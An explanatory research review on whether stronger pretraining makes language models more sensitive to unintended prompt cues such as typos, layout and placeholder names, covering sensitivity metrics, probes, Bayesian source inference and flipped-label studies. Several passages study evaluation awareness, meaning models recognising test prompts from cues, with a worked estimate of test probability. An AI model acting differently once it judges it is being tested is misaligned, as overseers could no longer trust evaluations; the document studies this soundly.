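# Does stronger pretraining make language models more sensitive to unintended cues in their inputs?

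## What the question means and how sensitivity is measured

A large language model extends a piece of text, called the prompt, by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Besides the writer's message, a prompt has spacing, punctuation, spelling quality, a dialect, a layout, and sometimes a placeholder name or a bug in pasted code. Unintended cues are features like these that the writer did not mean as information, but they can still change what a model does. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. The published evidence is mixed on whether better pretraining makes models more or less sensitive to such cues.

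Take a small request. In clean form it reads "A shop sells pens in packs of 12. How many packs do I need for 100 pens?" Someone typing fast on a phone might send "shop sels pens in pakcs of 12 how many do i ned for 100". A test author would more likely write "Question 14. A shop sells pens in packs of 12. What is the minimum number of packs required for 100 pens? (A) 8 (B) 9 (C) 10 (D) 12". The right answer is nine every time, but a reader could guess quite different things about where each version came from. The clean one gives little away. The misspelt one suggests haste, or a child, or someone writing in a second language, and any of those guesses might reasonably alter the tone of the reply, though not the number in it. The numbered one looks like an exam, or like a benchmark, a standard set of questions that researchers use to score models. (It also supplies four candidate answers, so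 it does not quite keep the meaning fixed.)

Models cite such cues when asked whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the stated reasons into four groups: multiple-choice framing and stiff phrasing, artificial names, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. The smallest models gave reasons almost entirely from the first two groups, while larger models cited the last two more often.

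### Pretraining, post-training and the base model

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are adjusted so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text whether or not that means answering a question. Given the pens question, it might produce the answer or question 15. Researchers who want a base model to do a task therefore often place a few solved cases, called few-shot examples, before the new one, and the model continues the pattern.

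Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. "Stronger pretraining" refers only to the earlier stage and means using more parameters, more or better text, or both.

The boundary between the stages is blurry. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens in "midtraining", then a stage for long documents. Its developers chose the data for the later stages partly to strengthen instruction following and reasoning, so a base model of this kind has already had some preparation for use as an assistant.

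### Detection, inference and influence

Calling a model "sensitive" to typos can mean three things. The model may detect them, as shown by its internal state or its answers to direct questions. It may treat them as evidence and change its estimate of who is writing or what the situation is. Or the typos may affect how it does the task, so that its reply to the pens question changes.

Detection does not always lead to inference, nor inference to influence, though people conflate the three because they seem to follow in sequence. Influence can also occur without inference. A misspelling may split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, and the model may then get the arithmetic wrong without having guessed anything about the writer. One way to tell the cases apart is by the direction of the change. Disruption alone should produce errors with no consistent pattern. An inference that the writer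 is a child should make replies use shorter words and simpler explanations, and a different cue to the same fact, such as a mention of homework, should have the same effect.

It is easy to find cues that a model detects but that have little influence on its answers. Sclar and colleagues ran prompts in ten formats through Llama-2-7B and trained a classifier to identify the format from the model's last internal layer just before it began to answer. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing. The effect of format on the model's accuracy varied much more across tasks. It correlated only moderately (0.42 when the prompt included one solved example) with how easily the formats could be told apart using a two-number summary of that layer.

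*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) provides a sharper test by measuring detection and influence separately on the same material. In its scenarios, two sources disagree, and one has been right in seven of eight earlier reports while the other has been right in four of eight. To measure detection, the researchers ask the model which source has the better record. To measure influence, they ask it in a separate request, with no memory of the first, which source it believes. They then swap the two records and measure how many percentage points the model's choices shift. They also vary the order in which the reports appear, which is much closer to an unintended cue than a source's record is.

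| Qwen3.5 model | Valid answers | Names the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 45.7% | 19.0% | 8.6 points | 0.0 points |
| 9 billion | 100% | 87.2% | 0.3 points | 20.8 points |
| 27 billion | 100% | 99.2% | 0.7 points | −43.7 points |

From the smallest model to the largest, detection of the better source rises from 19% to 99%, while its influence falls from 8.6 points to under one. The smallest model's results deserve little weight because more than half its answers were unusable, but between the two larger models detection still improves while influence stays near zero. In scenarios where the 27-billion-parameter model correctly identified the better source both times, the effect was still only 0.7 points, so failure to notice the better source can't explain its weak influence. The influence of text order, by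 contrast, roughly doubled between the two larger models and changed direction.

A low figure in the fourth column is not a good result, because a model should take a source's record into account. The figure can also change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in the prompt, the effect of swapping records in the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and it reached 64.4 when they added an explicit rule for weighing evidence. GPT-6 Sol, which had perfect detection, reversed its choice every time without either addition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research that found a similarly loose link between recognising a test and acting on that recognition.

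### Why pretraining is hard to isolate

None of these figures isolates the effect of pretraining, because two commercial products differ in size, data, architecture and post-training at once. Sensitivity also varies between successive releases of the same size. In the same experiment, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 had text-order effects of 43.7, 28.1 and 8.2 points.

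Post-training can raise or lower sensitivity. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on an index where higher values mean more sensitivity. The chat version scored lower when the template of multiple-choice questions changed (0.81 against 1.12), but much higher when open-ended requests were paraphrased (0.66 against 0.25). Comparing a small chat model with a large one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because post-training may also have changed their sensitivity.

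Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives better evidence, because the developer usually trains them in similar, though not identical, ways. For example, the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) were trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens respectively. More parameters and more training text both count as stronger pretraining, but their effects can't be separated using a trend across these three models.

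Base models are better still, because a difference found after post-training may come from the post-training objectives or data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for measuring only base models in a study of model architecture. The researchers trained 64 models from scratch and, within each comparison, matched the training tokens, the order of the data and the random seed. The same controls suit the study of cues, but they limit scale because few groups can afford to train large models repeatedly. *Physics of Language Models* also warns that differences between architectures can nearly disappear at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so a null result from a small, careful experiment may not hold for a large model.

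Measuring what post-training adds requires comparing the same model before and after it. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, and argues that most existing work cannot show what fine-tuning changed because it compares different released checkpoints.

Base models often need few-shot examples to do a task at all, and these examples reduce the sensitivity being measured. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered the base Mistral-7B model's sensitivity to template changes on multiple-choice questions from 1.22 to 0.20 on Chatterjee and colleagues' index. Comparisons across model sizes therefore have to hold the number of examples constant.

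### Measures based on accuracy

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be versions of a prompt with the same meaning, and $A(p_i)$ the model's accuracy on a set of questions under version $p_i$. Sclar and colleagues define the spread as the gap between the best version and the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i) - \min_i A(p_i)$$

The standard deviation, which *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses, takes in every version. With $\bar{A}$ for the mean accuracy,

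$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(A(p_i)-\bar{A}\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about pens and gets 80 right in clean form, 74 with typos and 62 in exam layout. The spread between the highest and lowest scores is 18 points. The mean is 72, the deviations from it are 8, 2 and −10, and the standard deviation is about 7.5 points.

Spread tends to grow as more prompt versions are tested, so two spreads are comparable only if they use the same number of versions. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation changes less as versions are added, and it need not follow average performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites figures for the Llama-2 chat models in which the standard deviation rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters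 to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though the mean score improved.

Results vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. *ReJump* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the standard deviation across prompts by the standard deviation across repeated runs of one prompt with different random seeds. A ratio near 1 means that results varied about as much between runs of the same prompt as between differently worded prompts.

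Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right under each of two prompt versions, but only 55 of those questions are the same, the spread is zero even though 30 questions changed between right and wrong. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) captures these changes by taking the difference in correctness between every pair of versions on each question and averaging the results, which gives 0.30 in this example.

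### The POSIX index

Accuracy is blind to a change from one wrong answer to another, and to a change in confidence that leaves the answer standing. The POSIX index, short for prompt sensitivity index, works on the model's probabilities and ignores which answer is correct. Take $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, let $y_j$ be the model's reply to $x_j$, and let $L_j$ be the length of that reply in tokens. Then

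$$d_{ij} = \frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}, \qquad \psi = \text{the mean of } d_{ij} \text{ over all ordered pairs with } i \neq j$$

$\psi$ measures how much the log-probability of a given reply changes when its prompt is replaced with an equivalent one. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the sets of prompts in a dataset.

Suppose the model answers "B", a single token, to both the clean and the misspelt request, with probability 0.8 for the clean one and 0.4 for the misspelt one. Each of the two cross-comparisons gives $|\log 2| \approx 0.69$, so their average is also 0.69, while the spread is zero. A model that ignored the spelling would score zero on both measures.

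POSIX depends on how confident a model is as well as how often its answers change, which can bias comparisons between model sizes. Suppose a change of layout flips a model's answer on a two-option question. If the probability of "A" falls from 55% to 45%, $\psi$ is 0.20. If it falls from 95% to 5%, $\psi$ is 2.94. Both flips would have the same effect on accuracy. If larger models are also more confident, their POSIX can be higher even though they don't change their answers more often.

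*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's output score into contributions from combinations of words. In its example cases, where two prompt layouts produced the same answer, 60 to 80% of the important contributions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that changing the layout did not affect the computation.

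### Probes and AUROC

For detection, the usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. One might train it to tell misspelt prompts from clean ones. It assigns each prompt a score $s$, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random misspelt prompt outscores a random clean one, with ties counting half:

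$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{typo}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{typo}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

Three misspelt prompts might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean prompts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The misspelt prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation.

A high probe score shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, probed Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. At every size, a probe could read the variable under study with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest copy. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes of equal size in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step.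 The push was deliberately mild and applied at a single point in the network, so a stronger intervention might have had an effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in one of four models, Qwen3 14B. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a probe in all six models, though at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test showed no sign of awareness.

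A better way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments of this type, in which a probe's success did not reliably indicate how important the information was to the task.

### What each answer would predict

If stronger pretraining makes models more sensitive, then larger base models should change their output more when a cue appears than smaller ones from the same family trained on comparable text, and not merely have higher AUROC. This should hold for stray spacing as well as for dialect. If they are more sensitive because they use cues as evidence, the changes should also fit the context that the cue implies, and should shrink when researchers erase the model's internal representation of the cue.

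The answer can be no even if probes detect the cues better with every increase in model size, as long as the cues' effect on output stays level or declines. A smaller spread in accuracy across versions of the input is not enough to show that the effect has declined, because a model that gets at least 95% right on every version cannot have a spread above five points, however it arrives at its answers. Confirming the decline requires harder questions or a measure based on probabilities.

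The remaining possibility is that the trend depends on the cue. Spelling errors, dialect and exam numbering help predict what text comes next, so a better predictor is likely to use them. A dash in place of a colon mostly doesn't help, so its influence should fade as pretraining gets stronger. Testing this explanation requires sorting the cues into these two groups before measuring sensitivity, because groups chosen afterward would fit any data.

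## Theoretical reasons to expect more or less sensitivity

A language model predicts text better if it can work out where the text came from. An exam continues differently from a text message, and code that already has bugs is more likely to continue with more bugs. The training objective rewards using such cues, but it also rewards ignoring differences that don't help prediction. In theory, then, stronger pretraining could make a model more sensitive to some cues and less sensitive to others.

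### Inferring the source of a text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea of source inference into mathematical form. They suppose that each training document has a hidden "concept" $\theta$, which determines how likely each token is to follow the ones before it. In the concept for short biographies, for example, a nationality follows a name and an occupation follows the nationality. The model never sees $\theta$, so its best prediction is an average over all the concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

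$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

Each concept's weight starts from how common the concept is in the training text, and rises or falls according to how well the concept predicts the prompt. This would explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from solved examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. For example, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" both raise the weight of the biography concept, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

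Prompts of this kind are unnatural documents, since no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the prediction still converges on the best one if every wrong concept $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side measures how much better the correct concept $\theta^*$ predicts the $k$ tokens of an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from how each example starts and from the delimiter (the line break or symbol that separates examples).

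The delimiter is the part of this theory closest to an unintended cue. Xie and colleagues assume that no delimiter is much more common under one concept than another, but real delimiters can violate that assumption. Suppose each solved example favours the right concept by a factor of 1.5, while a delimiter typical of exams favours a wrong one by a factor of 2. If every delimiter counts as new evidence, ten examples favour the wrong concept by about 18 to 1. But writers usually choose one delimiter and repeat it. A predictor that had learned this would count the delimiter only once, and the evidence would then favour the right concept by about 29 to 1.

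Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers reached accuracies of 60%, 81% and 85%. The two larger models predicted held-out text equally well, so size may help beyond its effect on prediction, but the error margins on their accuracies overlapped and the difference vanished with 150 symbols. Reordering the same four examples also changed the four-layer model's accuracy by 10 to 40%. The researchers had drawn the examples independently, so their order carried no information about the concept. The model was therefore sensitive to an uninformative feature even on data built to fit the theory.

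Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that the hidden source is often a person. He claims that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context, and that these representations then affect the text the models generate. His simplest demonstration uses an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author: those who believe a set of statements A, those who believe a different set B, and those who believe both sets. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

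For real language models, Andreas cites a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, about 38% of answers were true. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither prompt contained facts about the questions.

These results support the idea that models adjust to an inferred author. In each case, however, the evidence about the author was in what the text said, and the prompt writers meant "Professor Smith" to have an effect. The theory doesn't distinguish deliberate from accidental evidence, so it predicts that typos should work the same way, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

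### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the prompts a model receives are tests, and that a placeholder name such as "John Doe" is ten times as likely in a test as in an ordinary request. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 10 = 1.11, \qquad p(\text{test}\mid\text{name}) = \frac{1.11}{1+1.11} \approx 53\%$$

A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 11.1 and the probability to 92%. If a model cannot detect either cue, its estimate stays at 10%.

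How much this changes behaviour depends on how differently tests and ordinary requests continue. Suppose a bare option letter comes next in 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary requests. The model's predicted probability of a bare letter is then the average of those two figures, weighted by the probability that the input is a test.

| Cues the model registers | Probability of a test | Probability of a bare letter |
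|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 26% |
| One | 53% | 52% |
| Two | 92% | 75% |

The number of packs in the pens question, by contrast, is nine in either setting.

If placeholder names really are ten times as likely in tests as among real users, the correct estimate is 53%, and a model that stays at 10% is missing evidence. If they are equally common in both, the correct estimate is 10% however many of them appear, and a model that estimates 92% is reading too much into them. A model can over-read placeholders this way even if it learned the ratio perfectly from its pretraining text, because its users may write differently, for instance by replacing real names with placeholders to protect someone's privacy.

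A model can also have the right ratio for each cue and still reach the wrong answer. If one template always produces both the name and the second cue, the second cue adds no information and the probability should stay at 53%. If only 1% of prompts are tests, the probability after two independent cues should be about 50%, not 92%. Better pretraining can teach a model to notice cues and judge how they occur together in its training text, but it can't teach the model what proportion of future prompts will be tests.

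### How closely trained models follow the ideal

The link between better prediction and better inference is exact when training sequences come from a fixed family of sources. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compare a trained predictor $Q$ with the ideal Bayesian predictor $Q_B$, which knows the family but not the source of the current sequence:

$$\text{expected loss of } Q \;=\; \text{expected loss of } Q_B \;+\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(Q_B\,\|\,Q)\bigr]$$

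The last term is zero only when the two predictors agree, so any fall in expected loss brings $Q$ closer to ideal inference.

In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, stronger models found structure that weaker ones missed. In one family of sequences, each symbol encoded a pair of values that followed separate patterns, and the code changed with every sequence. They measured each model's extra loss compared with a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits per token, slightly worse than a Bayesian calculation that ignored the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040, close to the 0.038 of an ideal predictor that had to infer the source. Size and training changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) likewise found that small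 transformers closely tracked exact posteriors in two controlled tasks.

Even the ideal predictor reads too much into some sequences. In another of Feder and Urbanke's families, the order of earlier tokens helped prediction in most sequences but was useless in some. Where order was useless, a transformer trained on ordered sequences did worse than one trained on shuffled sequences, which could not have learned to use order. The ideal predictor had a similar disadvantage. Looking for a cue that usually helps gives the best predictions on average, but it makes predictions worse when the cue is uninformative.

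Longer prompts don't always correct the mistake. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols in a way never used in training, the transformer's extra loss in one setting was still 2.31 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with 2.30 for the ideal predictor. No source in the training family fitted the scrambled sequences. By analogy, a model whose training text contained placeholder names only in tests might keep misreading an ordinary user who uses one, however long the conversation. These transformers had at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols, so applying the result to language models is a large extrapolation.

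Tests on actual language models are less favourable to the theory. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data in which the order of observations carried no information. If a Bayesian predictor for such data first fills in missing observations with its own guesses, its forecast should stay the same on average, because the guesses add no information. The models' forecasts met this condition over short runs of guesses but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

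Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is a good reason not to expect a real model to give exactly 53%, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that cues push predictions toward a plausible source. Models learn from documents in which order usually matters, so they may treat a list as ordered even when an experimenter has designed it so that order doesn't matter.

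### Why larger models might keep weak signals

Another argument for more sensitivity, which doesn't involve inference about a source, began with experiments on wrong labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models solved examples of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and flipped a growing share of the labels. They still scored the test questions against the correct answers, so a model that fully followed the flipped examples would score close to zero.

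Small models' predictions mostly stayed the same when the labels were flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. That model had been post-trained, so Google's PaLM gives cleaner evidence, because its three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, shared the same training data and procedure. The accuracy of the PaLM base models fell as low as 31%, well below random guessing. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the drop, since GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing even at about 175 billion parameters. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

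Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, explain the pattern with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of $d$ features and $y_i$ is a weighted sum of them. The weights $w$ are new in every prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples and apply them to a new input $x_q$. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps, and its prediction reduces to

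$$\hat y = \Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} U\, x_q$$

The average in brackets measures how each feature varied with the answer. The matrix $U$, which combines the attention layer's key and query matrices, determines which features count. Shi and colleagues define the model's size as the rank $r$ of $U$, which is the number of independent directions in the features that $U$ can use.

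Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the variances of the inputs along their independent directions, and $\operatorname{tr} D$ the sum of these variances. Theorem 4.1 gives the weights that minimise the pretraining error:

$$v_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \operatorname{tr} D} \quad\text{for } i \le r, \qquad v_i = 0 \quad\text{for } i > r$$

A model with limited rank does best by using only the directions with the most variance, because they account for most of the variation in the answers. For variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 (which sum to 5.25) and $N = 20$, the weights are as follows.

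| Variance $\lambda_i$ | Weight $v_i$ if kept | Share of true effect recovered, $\lambda_i v_i$ | Ranks that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 90% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 76% | 2, 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.90 | 48% | 3 only |

The weakest direction gets the largest weight, but only to compensate for its small variance. The third column shows how much of each direction's true effect reaches the prediction on average, and this is lowest for the weakest direction. Large models differ from small ones in that the weak directions affect their predictions at all.

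Keeping them hurts when the task doesn't need them. If only the first $r$ directions matter, a model of higher rank $r'$ has a larger expected squared error on a prompt with $M$ examples. Theorem 4.3 gives the difference:

$$\frac{1}{M}\Bigl(\operatorname{Var}(\text{clean labels}) + \sigma^2\Bigr)\sum_{i=r+1}^{r'} (\lambda_i v_i)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the labels. When $M = 16$, the labels are clean, and the task depends only on the strongest direction, with a true weight of 1, the expected error is 0.44 at rank 1 and 0.65 at rank 3. The rank-3 error is higher because, in so few examples, the useless features line up with the answer by chance. Label errors with a variance of 4 raise the figures to 0.65 and 1.05, which doubles the gap. But if all three directions matter equally and the labels are clean, the expected error is 1.76 at rank 1 and 0.94 at rank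 3. The theory therefore predicts that larger models are worse only where the extra directions add more noise than signal.

Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a nonlinear model with two layers, where size means the number of attention heads. They also repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further in the larger models, and the pattern was at least as strong in base models as in chat models. In a smaller check, they added an irrelevant sentence to each review. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. However, attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence changed the answer.

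The theory may not extend far beyond the one-layer model. Real models differ in depth, width and training data, which a single rank doesn't capture. The theorem also compares only models that have finished learning, so it can't describe the effect of more pretraining text. Shi and colleagues add that the robustness gap requires noise in both pretraining and the prompt. They compare random variation in the inputs to a user's misspellings, but the theory models only features with more or less variance, not spelling. A rare typo might be a weak direction because it contributes little variance, and still be strong evidence about the writer. Weak directions also differ from non-robust features, which by definition a trivial change can reverse.

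Flipped labels are also an odd example of noise, because someone who supplies 16 examples with the labels reversed has given consistent evidence that "positive" now means "negative". A model that follows them has understood the prompt. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe the result as an ability that emerges with scale, while Shi and colleagues describe it as a lack of robustness. The experiments show that larger base models gave the prompt more weight relative to what they had learned in pretraining, but not that this extends to features the writer never meant as information.

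### The argument from learned invariance

A weak model may react to a dash in place of a colon only because it hasn't seen enough text to learn that the difference doesn't affect the meaning. In that case, stronger pretraining should reduce sensitivity.

Feder and Urbanke give a small-scale example. They looked at predictions made just after a symbol first appeared, when the only evidence was what had followed other symbols. In one family that evidence was useful, and the transformer used it to beat a uniform guess by 0.79 bits. In another it was worthless, and the transformer trained on that family guessed almost uniformly, while a cruder predictor based on symbol counts did worse than a uniform guess. The second family was an easy case because the evidence was worthless throughout that model's training. A language model has to learn when to ignore typos and layout, because they are informative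 in only some documents.

Post-training could add to the pressure to ignore cues such as typos. A developer who rewards correct answers gives "nine packs" the same reward whether or not the request contained typos. This pressure is direct only if the training data includes several versions of the same request, and other rewards may have the opposite effect. For example, if raters prefer simple explanations for children, training will reward a model for noticing signs that the writer is a child.

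The flipped-label experiments partly support this. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even when every label in the examples was wrong. Instruction tuning also made models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. It therefore strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of words without teaching them to disregard the examples. This is a kind of stability, although the models were resisting deliberately flipped labels rather than unintended cues.

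If models had learned to treat equivalent prompts alike, their internal states for those prompts might be expected to converge. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* tests this with a bound. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's internal states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability it gives to the next token $y$. For a small difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, the change in log-probability is approximately the gradient times $\Delta h$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

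$$\bigl|\log \pi(y\mid h_1) - \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\bigr| \;\lesssim\; \bigl\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\bigr\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the state, and $\|\Delta h\|$ measures how far apart the two prompts' states are. If a model merged equivalent prompts, $\|\Delta h\|$ and the bound would both be close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In most comparisons, typos pushed the states furthest apart, followed by spacing, capitalization and punctuation errors, and then paraphrases.

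This counts against the simplest form of the invariance argument, in which a model discards a prompt's form and keeps its meaning. It doesn't show that the outputs must differ, because a high bound allows a large change without requiring one. For example, if the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the states differ by (0, 70), the bound is 7 but the approximate change is zero. The approximation is also meant for small differences, and 70 may not be small.

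*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* contrasts this dispersal with an image classifier whose states for pictures of the same class moved closer together. But the paper rescaled every classifier state to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is clearly on another scale, and part of its growth may come from states getting longer overall.

The researchers got more direct evidence by replacing the state for one prompt with the state for an equivalent prompt partway through the network. In Qwen1.5 4B, this cut the average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. The differences in output therefore pass through these states. But copying a whole state transfers everything the model has computed about the other prompt, so the experiment doesn't identify which feature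 was responsible.

The prompts also differed in ways that matter for predicting text. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last answer option, and different words are likely to follow each. A model that ignored this difference would predict the next token less accurately. Learned invariance is therefore more plausible for the answer a model eventually gives than for its internal states or its next token. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how invariance changes with much stronger pretraining.

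### Leftover pretraining reflexes

Some odd responses may come from memorised text rather than inference about a source. In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots have given the same answer to altered versions where it no longer fits. For instance, if the mother dies in the crash instead, a model may still reply that the surgeon is the mother.

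One explanation is that pretraining text contains many copies of the original riddle and very few variants, so the model learns to link the familiar wording directly to the memorised answer. Post-training doesn't remove this link, and a prompt that closely matches the original triggers it. The familiar wording then acts as an unintended cue, strong enough to override a change that should alter the answer. Models sometimes give the stock answer even after identifying the change or being told about it, which suggests that the problem isn't simply an inability to reason about the new version.

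The same account might explain why a chatbot would drift into the style of the text it is reading. When asked to summarise a Reddit discussion, OpenAI's o3 wrote "many of you" as if addressing the forum's members. It is harder to tell why a chatbot would match the user's own style, because post-training that rewards pleasing replies could also cause this.

Almost any strange answer can be explained as a reflex after the fact, and much of what models do doesn't fit that explanation, so it makes sense to consider first whether the model is playing a character that the prompt suggests or reasoning from a false belief. The effect of stronger pretraining is also unclear, since more exposure to the riddle should strengthen the memorised answer, while better reasoning should help the model override it.

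Rewording the altered riddle is one way to tell a reflex from source inference. A reflex depends on close resemblance to the memorised text, so it should weaken if the riddle keeps its logic but has new characters, setting and phrasing. An inference about the writer should persist if the new version still suggests the same kind of writer.

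## Training experiments on which features a model comes to use

Researchers who control a model's training can change the content or amount of the training data and see which features the model then relies on. Most early experiments used image classifiers or small language models that sorted sentences into two classes, so the results apply only indirectly to a chatbot reading a misspelt request.

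### Features that predict well but break easily

A change too slight for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a deer. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the classifier has learned patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label, and that the alteration reverses these patterns.

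They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

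$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.6 with the label, but the permitted changes can lower one by at most 0.1 and the other by as much as 0.9. The first feature is robust, because its agreement never falls below 0.5. The second can fall to −0.3, which means that on average it points to the wrong label. Ordinary training does not favor the robust feature, because the two are equally useful on unaltered images.

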